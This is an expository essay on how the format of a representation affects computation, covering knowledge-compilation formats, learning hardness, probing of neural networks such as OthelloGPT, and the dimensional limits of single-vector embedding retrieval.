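Logicians call an assignment of yes or no to all the variables a *model* of the formula if it makes the formula true. Here a model is an acceptable guest list. The formats that matter most here are these:

- **CNF** (conjunctive normal form) is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of variables or negated variables. The party rule above is in CNF.
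- **DNF** (disjunctive normal form) is an "or" of terms, each of which is an "and" of variables or negated variables.
- An **OBDD** (ordered binary decision diagram) is a flow chart. Each box asks about one variable, every route asks about the variables in the same order, and each route ends at "true" or "false". Routes may merge, which can keep the chart small.
- **DNNF** (decomposable negation normal form) allows any nesting of "and" and "or" over variables and negated variables, provided that the parts of each "and" have no variable in common.
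- **d-DNNF** adds the condition that no two alternatives of an "or" can be true together.

Each of these formats can express every formula, so none loses information. The table shows which questions a reader can always answer in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's size. Each "No" depends on the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP.

| Format | Consistency: does it have a model? | Validity: is it always true? | Counting: how many models? | Equivalence: do two formulas agree? |
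|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNF | No | Yes | No | No |
| DNF | Yes | No | No | No |
| DNNF | Yes | No | No | No |
| d-DNNF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| OBDD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In CNF, clauses can share variables, so a choice that satisfies one clause may break another, and a reader may have to try a great many combinations to satisfy them all. In DNNF, the parts of an "and" share no variables, so a reader can check each part separately without the choices conflicting.

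Counting also needs the extra condition in d-DNNF, that the alternatives in an "or" are mutually exclusive. For one couple, A is true in two of the four possibilities and B is true in two, but only three satisfy "A or B". Adding two and two gives four because it counts the case where both come to the party twice over. Rewriting the clause as "A, or else B without A" makes the alternatives exclusive, and the count becomes 2 + 1 = 3. The couples share no variables, so their counts can be multiplied to show that the party rule has 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 models, without listing them.

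The price is size. Here are the party rule and another rule, that an odd number of twenty people must come, in four formats:

| Format | At least one of each couple | An odd number of twenty people |
|---|---|---|
| CNF | 20 clauses | 524,288 clauses |
| DNF | 1,048,576 terms | 524,288 terms |
| OBDD | 40 boxes | 39 boxes |
| List of all models | 3,486,784,401 entries | 524,288 entries |

The OBDD works well for both rules, but only because its order suits the first one. If every A came before any B in that order, the OBDD would need more than a million boxes to record which of the twenty A's were staying away.

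Darwiche and Marquis show that the pattern is general. In the order DNNF, d-DNNF, OBDD, list of models, the size of each format can, for some formulas, grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the one before it. For the step from DNNF to d-DNNF, this result depends on another widely accepted conjecture. The later formats are also worse for some purposes. A program can remove any set of variables from a DNNF in polynomial time while keeping everything the formula implies about the remaining variables, but not from an OBDD. Some planning programs of the time used OBDDs even though they depended on this operation.

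Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that makes a format without these drawbacks very unlikely. Under a similar conjecture, no format can store every formula in polynomial size and also allow the question of whether a given clause follows from the formula to be answered in polynomial time. This supports the premise that equal information can require unequal amounts of computation more strongly than any single example, since it also covers formats not yet invented. The result still concerns only the worst case. Programs routinely settle the consistency of large CNF formulas that arise in practice, and a "no" in the table means only that some formulas will be too hard for them.

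Based on the map, Darwiche and Marquis advise listing the questions and operations an application needs, then choosing the most compact format that supports all of them in polynomial time. Converting a formula may take a long time, but the user converts it only once and can then ask many questions. The advice works only if the user knows the questions beforehand.

### Paying with what the language can say

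Another way to make questions quick to answer is to use a language that can't express everything. Darwiche and Marquis leave out one popular family, the Horn formulas, because of this limitation. A *Horn* formula is a CNF formula in which each clause has at most one variable without a "not". Checking the consistency of such a formula is fast, but it cannot express "Ann or Bob will come".

Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman (1987) described the general trade-off in *Expressiveness and Tractability in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. They argued that a language is expressive largely because it lets a writer leave details unspecified. If a database lists every employee with one department, a program can count the rows to find how many people work in sales. A richer language can also record that Ann works in sales or marketing, without saying which. Twenty statements like that leave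 2²⁰ combinations, and a program may have to reason about many of them to answer a question it could answer from the database by counting.

Adding one feature to a description language can make a question much harder to answer. Levesque and Brachman compared two languages for describing classes of things by how hard it is to tell whether one description is more general than another. In the simpler language, which allows descriptions such as "a person all of whose friends are doctors", the time needed grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. The other language can also restrict the relation, as in "a person all of whose *male* friends are doctors", and no polynomial-time method exists for it unless P = NP.

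This trade-off differs from the one on the map, though the two are easy to confuse. Converting a CNF to an OBDD keeps all the information but may make the representation larger. To move from the richer language to the database, a writer must either find out where Ann works or lose the statement about her.

### Can anyone tell which format a system uses?

The strongest challenge to the idea that representations have distinct formats came from a debate in psychology. In experiments in the early 1970s, people took longer to judge whether two drawings showed the same object when one drawing was rotated further from the other, as though they were turning a picture in their minds. Some psychologists concluded that the mind stores images. Others held that it stores abstract descriptions, or *propositions*.

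Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the matter. Suppose a theory has an encoding step E, which turns a stimulus into an internal state, a process T, which turns one state into the next, and a decoding step D, which turns a state into a response. Take any other format whose states correspond one to one with the original states, and let *m* be the translation into it, with a computable inverse m⁻¹. Then define

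E\*(s) = m(E(s)), T\*(r) = m(T(m⁻¹(r))), D\*(r) = D(m⁻¹(r))

The new system translates each state into the old system's representation, does what the old system would have done, and translates the result back into its own. It therefore gives the same response as the old system to every stimulus. Anderson also matched the timing by assuming that the new system runs its steps fast enough to fit the translations in.

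A system that imitates another may not need to convert between representations. To add 52, a system that stores remainders could convert (1, 2, 2) to 37, add, and convert 89 back, but it can also just add the remainders of 52, (1, 2, 3). Anderson's own example was a task in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. In an image theory, people rotate a grid of dots in small steps until it is upright. In a propositional theory, they could store the letter as a list of strokes, lengths and angles, and change the recorded orientation by a small amount at a time. Both theories predict that people take longer when the letter is tilted further. Pylyshyn (1979) also saw no difficulty in devising a propositional model that predicts the same reaction times.

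Format can still explain why some answers are harder to compute, even if a change of process can always make up for a change of format. Anderson asks whether behaviour reveals the format, whereas the premise about cost concerns how much computation an answer takes when the format and operations are already known. Comparing numbers in the remainder code takes many steps for a reader whose basic operations are small sums, even if a faster reader could do it so quickly that an observer wouldn't notice. Anderson's construction also needs the second format to keep every distinction of the first, so it doesn't apply when an encoder has dropped information.

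Psychologists answered the challenge with evidence beyond the responses. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* distinguishes *weakly equivalent* systems, which give the same outputs for the same inputs, from *strongly equivalent* ones, which also use the same procedure built from the same basic operations. Researchers test for strong equivalence by looking at side effects of the processing.

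Time is one such side effect. In a memory experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a short list and then said whether a new item was on it. As the list grew, "yes" and "no" answers slowed at the same rate, which suggested that people searched the whole list every time. If they had stopped once they found the item, each extra item on the list should have added only half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no", because on average they would have found it halfway through. The inference assumes that each comparison takes a constant time, which is the sort of assumption that can be changed in Anderson's mimic.

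Errors can reveal more about a system's format. People who have just read a list of words tend to confuse words that sound alike, even though they never heard them. Over longer periods they confuse words with similar meanings. The chapter takes this as evidence that short-term memory stores sounds and long-term memory stores meanings. The number codes show why errors can reveal a format. If a device stores 37 in decimal and one digit is off by one, the result is 27, 36, 38 or 47. If it stores the remainders (1, 2, 2) and one of them goes up by one, the result is 2, 58 or 52. Someone could still build a decimal device that makes the second kind of error, but it would need a special mechanism to do so.

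Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, rejected Anderson's conclusion and denied that the theorem supports it. He disputed the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, and held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

Anderson himself conceded that formats can differ greatly in efficiency. He observed that a programmer can store a picture or a string of text in a general-purpose list, but the program will run much more slowly, which is why programming languages added arrays and strings. He also discussed experiments in which more complex verbal material seemed to take longer to match, while more complex pictures did not. A theory with a single propositional format could reproduce this result, but only by assuming that the mind does not use its capacity for parallel processing when the material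 is verbal, an assumption he called "outrageously inefficient". He thought such evidence might show that the mind uses more than one format, but not what the formats are.

Correct answers alone do not reveal a system's representational format, and response times and errors reveal it only to someone who already has reason to believe something about the system's basic operations. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that evidence about timing and relative difficulty cannot decide between computational models of the mind unless the states in those models correspond to types of brain state. Anderson had made a similar exception for decisive physiological data, which he did not expect soon.

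Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network, and they know how much arithmetic each layer performs, so they can't assume that the network converts between formats without any computation. If a later layer needs a number's size and an earlier one has supplied only its remainders, some of the layers in between have to compute the size from those remainders.

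## Readers of limited power and the information they can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could find out, so it does not account for the work of computing a number's size from its remainders. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that also depends on the reader.

Take a class G of readers, each of which gives a probability for every possible answer. A reader's loss on one input is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer: 0 bits for certainty, 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter. Let H_G(Q) be the lowest average loss that readers in G can reach without seeing the representation, and H_G(Q | R) the lowest they can reach with it. The *usable information* in R about Q is the difference:

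I_G(R → Q) = H_G(Q) − H_G(Q | R)

Xu and colleagues require that readers be able to ignore the representation R, so seeing it never raises the lowest loss they can achieve. If the class G contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller class, usable information may be lower than mutual information, and it cannot be higher as long as the readers can state how common each answer is overall.

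### Exclusive-or

Suppose the representation consists of two fair coin tosses, a and b, each written as 0 or 1, and the question is whether they differ. The function that gives the answer is called *exclusive-or*. The tosses determine the answer, so the mutual information between the representation and the answer is 1 bit.

| a, b | Do they differ? | Linear score | a + b − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | c | 0 |
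| 0, 1 | Yes | c + w₂ | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | c + w₁ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | No | c + w₁ + w₂ | 0 |

A linear reader computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability of "yes" with the logistic function, which maps a score of 0 to 50% and higher scores to higher probabilities. For any weights, the two "yes" rows have the same average score as the two "no" rows. The loss is a convex function of the score, so unequal scores within either pair only increase the average loss, and the best choice is a score of 0 in every row. The average loss is then 1 bit per question, the same as without the tosses, so the usable information is 0 bits.

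Suppose a layer computes h = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 if both tosses are 1 and 0 otherwise. A linear reader that also receives h can compute a + b − 2h, the last column of the table. Making its weights larger can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information becomes 1 bit.

A linear reader can score better than chance even though it gains zero bits. If it answers "yes" unless both tosses are 0, it is right in three rows out of four. But its score for two 1s has to be higher than its score for a single 1, so it is most confident in the row it gets wrong. A reader that drew the same line but could assign a separate probability to each side would gain 0.31 bits. A small change in the class of readers changes the measure, so anyone who reports usable information has to specify the class.

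The data processing inequality still holds, since the mutual information is 1 bit before and after the layer. But the layer and a linear reader placed after it together form a reader that is not linear in a and b, and this combined reader is stronger than a linear reader of the original tosses. In general, processing raises usable information only when it does something that the readers in G couldn't have done. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption. For programs that process ordinary language, decrypting a message raises the usable information about its subject from almost none to plenty.

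### Finding a reader from examples

The definition assumes that the best reader in the class is already known, but a probe has to be trained on labelled examples to find it. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and that richer classes of readers need more examples for the same precision.

Some patterns are also harder to find than others. Clark and Thornton (1997), in *Trading spaces*, distinguished regularities visible in the statistics of the original data from those visible only after a systematic recoding. They called problems of the second kind "type-2". In exclusive-or, the smallest example, a is 1 in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, as is b, so neither toss alone correlates with the answer. The recoded value a + b − 2h correlates with it perfectly. Gaskell (1997), in *Type-2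 problems are difficult to learn, but generalize well (in general)*, replied that the distinction has limited value for predicting how well a learner will generalise, but is a better guide to how hard a regularity is to detect in the training data.

How hard a problem is depends on the learner. Suppose each example is a string of 100 bits, and the answer is whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. This is called a *parity* function. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) reports a proof that no learner can find such subsets efficiently if it works only from estimated averages over the data. A learner that uses individual examples can treat each one as an equation with 100 unknowns, one for whether each bit belongs to the subset, and solve the system after slightly more than 100 random examples. That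 method fails if some of the answers are wrong. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that case, and most researchers believe there is none.

The form in which a learner must state its answer matters too. Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, studied rules in three-term DNF, an "or" of three "and"s, such as "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)". The learner sees labelled cases and must produce, with high probability and in polynomial time, a formula that is nearly always right, however the cases are distributed. Pitt and Valiant proved that, unless RP = NP, no learner can do this if its formula must also be a three-term DNF. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time, never giving a false "yes" and missing a true one at most half the time. RP ≠ NP would imply P ≠ NP, and neither is proved. The News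 International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described P versus NP as unsolved in late November 2026, though Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk of unpublished breakthroughs.

The proof turns an NP-complete problem, colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match, into a learning problem. Each country has one feature. Each country also has a positive example, with a 0 for that country and 1s for all the others, and each pair of neighbours has a negative example, with 0s for only those two. If a colouring exists, then a formula with one term per colour fits all the examples, where each term is the "and" of the countries that do *not* have its colour. The positive example for France satisfies the term for France's colour, because that term leaves out France. The negative example for France and Spain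 satisfies no term, because the two have different colours, so every term includes at least one of them. Conversely, any three-term formula that fits the examples yields a colouring. A learner that gets every example right would therefore colour maps quickly.

The problem becomes easy if the learner may answer in 3-CNF, an "and" of clauses that each join at most three parts with "or". Every three-term DNF can be rewritten in this form, with one clause for each way of picking one part from each term. The example above becomes eight clauses, starting with "(a or c or e)". The learner lists all possible clauses (9,920 for 20 features) and crosses out each one that some positive example makes false. It never crosses out a clause of the true rule, so its formula never accepts a negative case, and with enough examples it rarely rejects a positive one.

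*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a learner allowed to answer in 3-CNF needs more examples for the same guarantee, because it has more formulas to choose from. The standard bound on the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of formulas, and for 20 features it is about a hundred times larger for 3-CNF than for three-term DNF. One could also change the data instead of the answer. If each of the 9,920 clauses becomes an input feature, the rule is a single "and" of features, which a simple learner can find.

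People can read a short DNF, and *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) points out that requiring a readable answer can therefore make a feasible learning problem infeasible. This result covers only one form of answer, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) stresses that such proofs leave open whether a learner with more expressive formulas could succeed. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (2019) shows that even two-term DNF is hard to learn for a reader that combines any fixed number of linear tests. All these proofs concern worst-case data, and Pitt and Valiant say that natural distributions may be easier.

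### A board inside a network

Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves such as "E3", and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network whose training data excluded one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

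Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes always had error rates above 20%. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appeared to be nonlinear "in an essential way".

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that when a nonlinear probe succeeds, the probe may have computed the board, rather than the model. Li and colleagues had two pieces of evidence against this. First, the same probes had error rates of about 26% on a network with random weights, so they couldn't work out the board from just any encoding of the moves. Second, changing the network's activations changed its play. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's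 top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They found 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes on the same network to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white.

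| Question about each square | Reader | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty? | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty? | One hidden layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty? | Linear | 99.6% |

Adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations flipped a disc about as well as the earlier, more complicated intervention. Adding the vector gave 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged.

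The two questions again differ by an exclusive-or. Black makes the odd-numbered moves, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one. To get from "mine" to "black", a reader has to check whether two yes-or-no facts match, which a linear reader can't do and a probe with a hidden layer does easily. The suspicion about the nonlinear probe was partly right, because the probe computed this last step itself. But that was all it computed, since the network had already kept track of which discs had been turned over.

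Always guessing the most common content of each square at each move scores only 61.8%, which doesn't account for the 75%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained linear probes on a record of who had placed a disc where, ignoring every later flip. These probes reached 76.8% for black and white, slightly better than the 74.5% that the paper's linear probes got from the network's activations. For "mine" and "theirs", the record gave 80.8% and the activations 98.6%. So a linear probe for black and white gets no information about flips from the network. This comparison resembles conditional usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as what a reader can gain from a representation beyond another variable it already has.

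*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions that its linear probes used and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the chance level for three possible answers, so the layer holds no second linear copy of the board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) argues that using a separate probe for each square misses structure that the directions for different squares share, because squares and colours are distinct concepts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the Othello experiments to seven families of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the board can be read linearly from both a one-layer and a four-layer network, but only the four-layer network uses it to choose moves.

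### How strong a probe should be

If a representation keeps all the information in its input, a strong enough probe with enough examples can learn to answer any question about that input, so its success shows very little about the format. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn regardless of the format. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early system that computes a vector for each word in its context. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

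A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the random score to 80.6% and hardly changed the real one. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity, the real score minus the random score, than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

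*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a weakness in the assumption behind control tasks, that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Its method, which replaces the probe with a prompt to the model, scored 74.48% on random labels. That made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that identifies the word already supplies half of what the control task needs, and some representations make the word's identity easier to use than others do. Low selectivity is therefore best read as a sign that the result is ambiguous, which is how Barez and colleagues read it.

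Researchers still use control tasks and now tailor them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to recognise which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when patched. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

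No single class of readers suits every purpose. A linear reader reasonably approximates the next layer, but testing whether the information is present at all requires a stronger reader and a control for what that reader contributes. A weak reader may fail only because it was trained to predict the wrong variable, as the linear probes for black and white were.

### Features that are not single directions

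Linear probes work so often that many researchers accept some version of the *linear representation hypothesis*. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) starts from a version in which each concept has its own direction and each activation is a sum of a few of these directions, with many more concepts than the activation vector has dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that probes have repeatedly found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and other features, and that pushing activations along these directions changes behaviour accordingly. But the paper calls the strong claim, that *all* features are clean and separate directions, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

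When researchers plot a model's activations for dates in two dimensions, the points often form a ring. Suppose the months sit on such a ring in calendar order. A linear reader of the two coordinates can separate any run of neighbouring months from the rest with a straight line, so it can answer "Is it summer?" It can't answer "Does the month have 31 days?" without mistakes, because the months with 31 days don't form a single run. If the model instead had a separate feature for each month, a linear reader could answer both questions.

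*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that a model may well have both one-dimensional features and curved structure. It found twelve month-related features in a learned dictionary of about 131,000 one-dimensional features, and recovered geometric structure of this kind from how strongly such features were active together, without using their directions. A ring in a plot is therefore weak evidence against one-dimensional features. Refuting the theory would take a curved structure that nobody can rebuild from such features, a test the paper accepts. *How to track your tangent space* allows both possibilities by treating activations as sums of nearly orthogonal shapes, only some of which are straight lines. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for the curved ones directly.

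Even when a feature is a single direction, a probe can mislead someone who uses it to read the feature. The probe's weights show one way to read the feature, but the vector the model adds to store it may point elsewhere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vectors that store and read a feature can be almost at right angles. Different features can also have almost the same storage direction and still be readable separately. Neither can happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1, but the hypothesis alone does not require that.

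## The capacity of a single vector in document search

Many search systems store each document as a single embedding. An encoder turns every document into a vector v of d numbers, and the system keeps these vectors in an index. When someone enters a query, an encoder turns that into a vector u of the same length. The system scores each document by the inner product

u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

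and returns the k documents with the highest scores. The vectors usually have length 1, so the score depends only on the angle between them. The method is fast because the system encodes each document once, before any query arrives.

The score is a weighted sum of the document's coordinates, so a query works like a linear probe whose weights come from the query encoder. To answer the query, the probe has to score every relevant document above every irrelevant one. The limits of linear probes therefore limit which sets of documents a search can return.

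If four documents sit at the corners of a square in two dimensions, the system can return four of the six possible pairs, but never two opposite corners. For the same reason, a linear probe could not group cats with lemons when their classes sat at opposite corners. Adding a third dimension removes the problem in both cases.

### A bound from packing balls

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general bound for collections of n documents. They require a safety margin, because noise or rounding could otherwise change the results. A set S of k documents is *realised with margin γ* if some query vector u_S of length 1 scores every document in S at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. If every set of k documents can be realised with margin γ, then

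C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n.

The proof starts with two different sets, S and T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S. The query for S must favour i, and the query for T must favour j:

u_S·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and u_T·(vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ

Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ. The document vectors have length 1, so vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2. An inner product can't exceed the product of its vectors' lengths, so u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart.

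The balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap, and all of them lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the small balls fit only if C(n, k)·γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d, which is the bound.

With 1,000 documents, pairs of results and γ = 0.1, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and 1 + 1/γ is 11. Five dimensions are too few, because 11⁵ is 161,051. Six pass the test, because 11⁶ is 1,771,561. Weller and colleagues give the minimum for larger cases at the same margin:

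| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

According to the paper, web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

The bound applies even when every document has a different vector. A thousand documents can all have different vectors in just two dimensions, and a reader with no restrictions on how it used those vectors could tell the documents apart. The limit comes from combining vectors of a fixed dimension with a reader that only ranks documents by their inner products with the query vector.

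Users may never ask for every possible set of documents, but Weller and colleagues argue that queries with logical operators can connect documents that otherwise have little in common. One query in the QUEST test collection, for example, asks for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand. QUEST has 325,000 documents and 20 relevant documents per query, which allows about 7 × 10⁹¹ result sets, but it tests only 3,357 queries. This count doesn't show that people want most of the possible sets, and Weller and colleagues say they can't predict which types of combination will fail.

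They also tested how many dimensions are needed in practice. Instead of using encoders, they had an optimiser adjust the vectors directly to fit the correct answers for all pairs of documents. This is easier than using a real encoder, which must compute its vectors from text. They added documents until the optimiser could no longer get every pair right. The largest collections it solved had 10 documents in 4 dimensions, 36 in 10, 120 in 20, 261 in 30 and 626 in 45. A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extending the curve to the sizes of real embeddings gives a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096, though these sizes are far beyond the last data point, at 45 dimensions.

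### Five dimensions are enough for any number of pairs

Without the margin, the required number of dimensions does not keep growing with the collection. The first version of the paper by Weller and colleagues gave a bound with no margin, based on *sign rank*. The table of correct answers has a row for each query and a column for each document, with a plus sign for relevant pairs and a minus sign for the others. Its sign rank is the smallest d for which d-dimensional query and document vectors exist whose inner products have these signs. The revised version cites work from 1985 that had already settled the sign rank when there is a query for every set of k documents. It depends only on k and is at most 2k + 1.

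A short construction shows why. Number the documents t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents 2 and 5, take the polynomial

p(t) = ½ − (t − 2)²(t − 5)²

Suppose document t has the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴) and a query should return only documents 2 and 5. The polynomial p(t) = ½ − (t − 2)²(t − 5)² equals ½ at t = 2 and t = 5. At every other whole number the product of the squares is at least 1, so p(t) is negative. The inner product of p's five coefficients with the vector of document t is p(t), so these coefficients can serve as the query vector. The same construction works for any other pair, and scaling all the vectors to length 1 doesn't change any signs. Five dimensions are therefore enough to return any pair from a collection of any size, and sets of k documents need 2k + 1 coefficients.

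Such a construction requires very high numerical precision. For document 1,000,000, the last coordinate is 10²⁴, and after scaling, the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents are almost equal. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated a margin that the construction guarantees. For pairs from 1,000 documents, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, far smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit numbers. This is consistent with the packing bound, which requires only one dimension at that margin.

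Sign rank also changes the meaning of the experiment with free vectors. In five dimensions the optimiser got no further than 14 documents, although solutions exist for any number. Weller and colleagues had used the InfoNCE loss, which compares the documents with each other for each query. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each pair of query and document separately as a match or not. The optimiser then got every pair right, with some positive margin, in about five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The cubic curve therefore describes what the optimiser can find with InfoNCE, and its extrapolations are not limits of the single-vector format.

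A useful format needs more than a tiny margin, and the main result of Bangachev and colleagues concerns large margins. Even with unlimited dimensions, no arrangement realises all sets of k documents with a margin much above 1/(2√k) when k is small compared with n. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k·log n is enough to get nearly this margin, and that doing so requires at least a constant times k·log(n/k) dimensions.

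The proof that few dimensions are enough uses a test for whether a query vector with margin m around zero exists. The test reverses the vectors of all irrelevant documents and leaves the relevant ones unchanged. The query exists exactly when no weighted average of all these vectors is shorter than m. A random projection into fewer dimensions roughly preserves the length of any average of a few vectors, and such averages closely approximate all other weighted averages. The projected documents therefore still pass the test, with almost the same margin.

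By this result, the number of dimensions required grows slowly with the size of the collection. For k = 10, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies log(n/k) by only 1.6. The constants in the proof are very large, though, so a designer can't use the result to choose the number of dimensions.

The ceiling of 1/(2√k) on the margin also affects the table's largest entries, which are for k = 100 and k = 1,000. They assume a margin of 0.1, but the ceiling is 0.05 for k = 100 and about 0.016 for k = 1,000, so no number of dimensions could provide that margin for all sets of either size. At a margin of 0.04, which is possible for k = 100, the packing bound for a million documents falls from 425 dimensions to 313.

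### Who likes quokkas?

Weller and colleagues also tested real embedding models, on a collection they call LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each naming a person and listing things that person likes. The 1,000 queries are questions such as "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two correct answers. All the correct answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly all of them. A smaller version contains only these 46 people's documents.

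The table shows *recall*, the percentage of correct documents that appear among the top results.

| Model | Full, top 2 | Full, top 100 | Small, top 2 | Small, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding (one vector) | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemini Embedding (one vector) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
| Promptriever (one vector) | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
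| BM25 (keyword matching) | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

The small version has only 46 documents, so a random top 20 would contain 43% of the correct ones on average. The single vectors have 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. BM25 in effect gives every word its own dimension, which suits this test, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the words for the liked things with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly.

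The bound can't explain these failures, because 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents in the experiment with free vectors. Weller and colleagues accept that the models must have other weaknesses. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses sign rank to make the same point about the full version. Each query has two correct documents, so five-dimensional vectors exist that would retrieve the correct documents for every query.

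S and colleagues then tested other explanations. Some of the liked items are easy to confuse, such as iced tea and black tea, and many consist of several tokens. Replacing the items with distinct single-token nouns raised recall in the top 10 only from about 1% to 3% for single-vector models. For models with several vectors per document, it raised recall in the top 2 from 27% to 96%.

The models' unfamiliarity with the material mattered more. Few real documents are lists of 48 unrelated things, and when S and colleagues fine-tuned single-vector models on part of the LIMIT data, recall in the top 10 rose from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had tried something similar, reached at most 2.8%, and concluded that unfamiliarity was not the problem. But their training examples used things that never appear in the test, while S and colleagues split the data at random, which probably made their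 test easier. Fine-tuning also reduced the single-vector models' recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, by more than 40%, compared with about 1% for models with several vectors.

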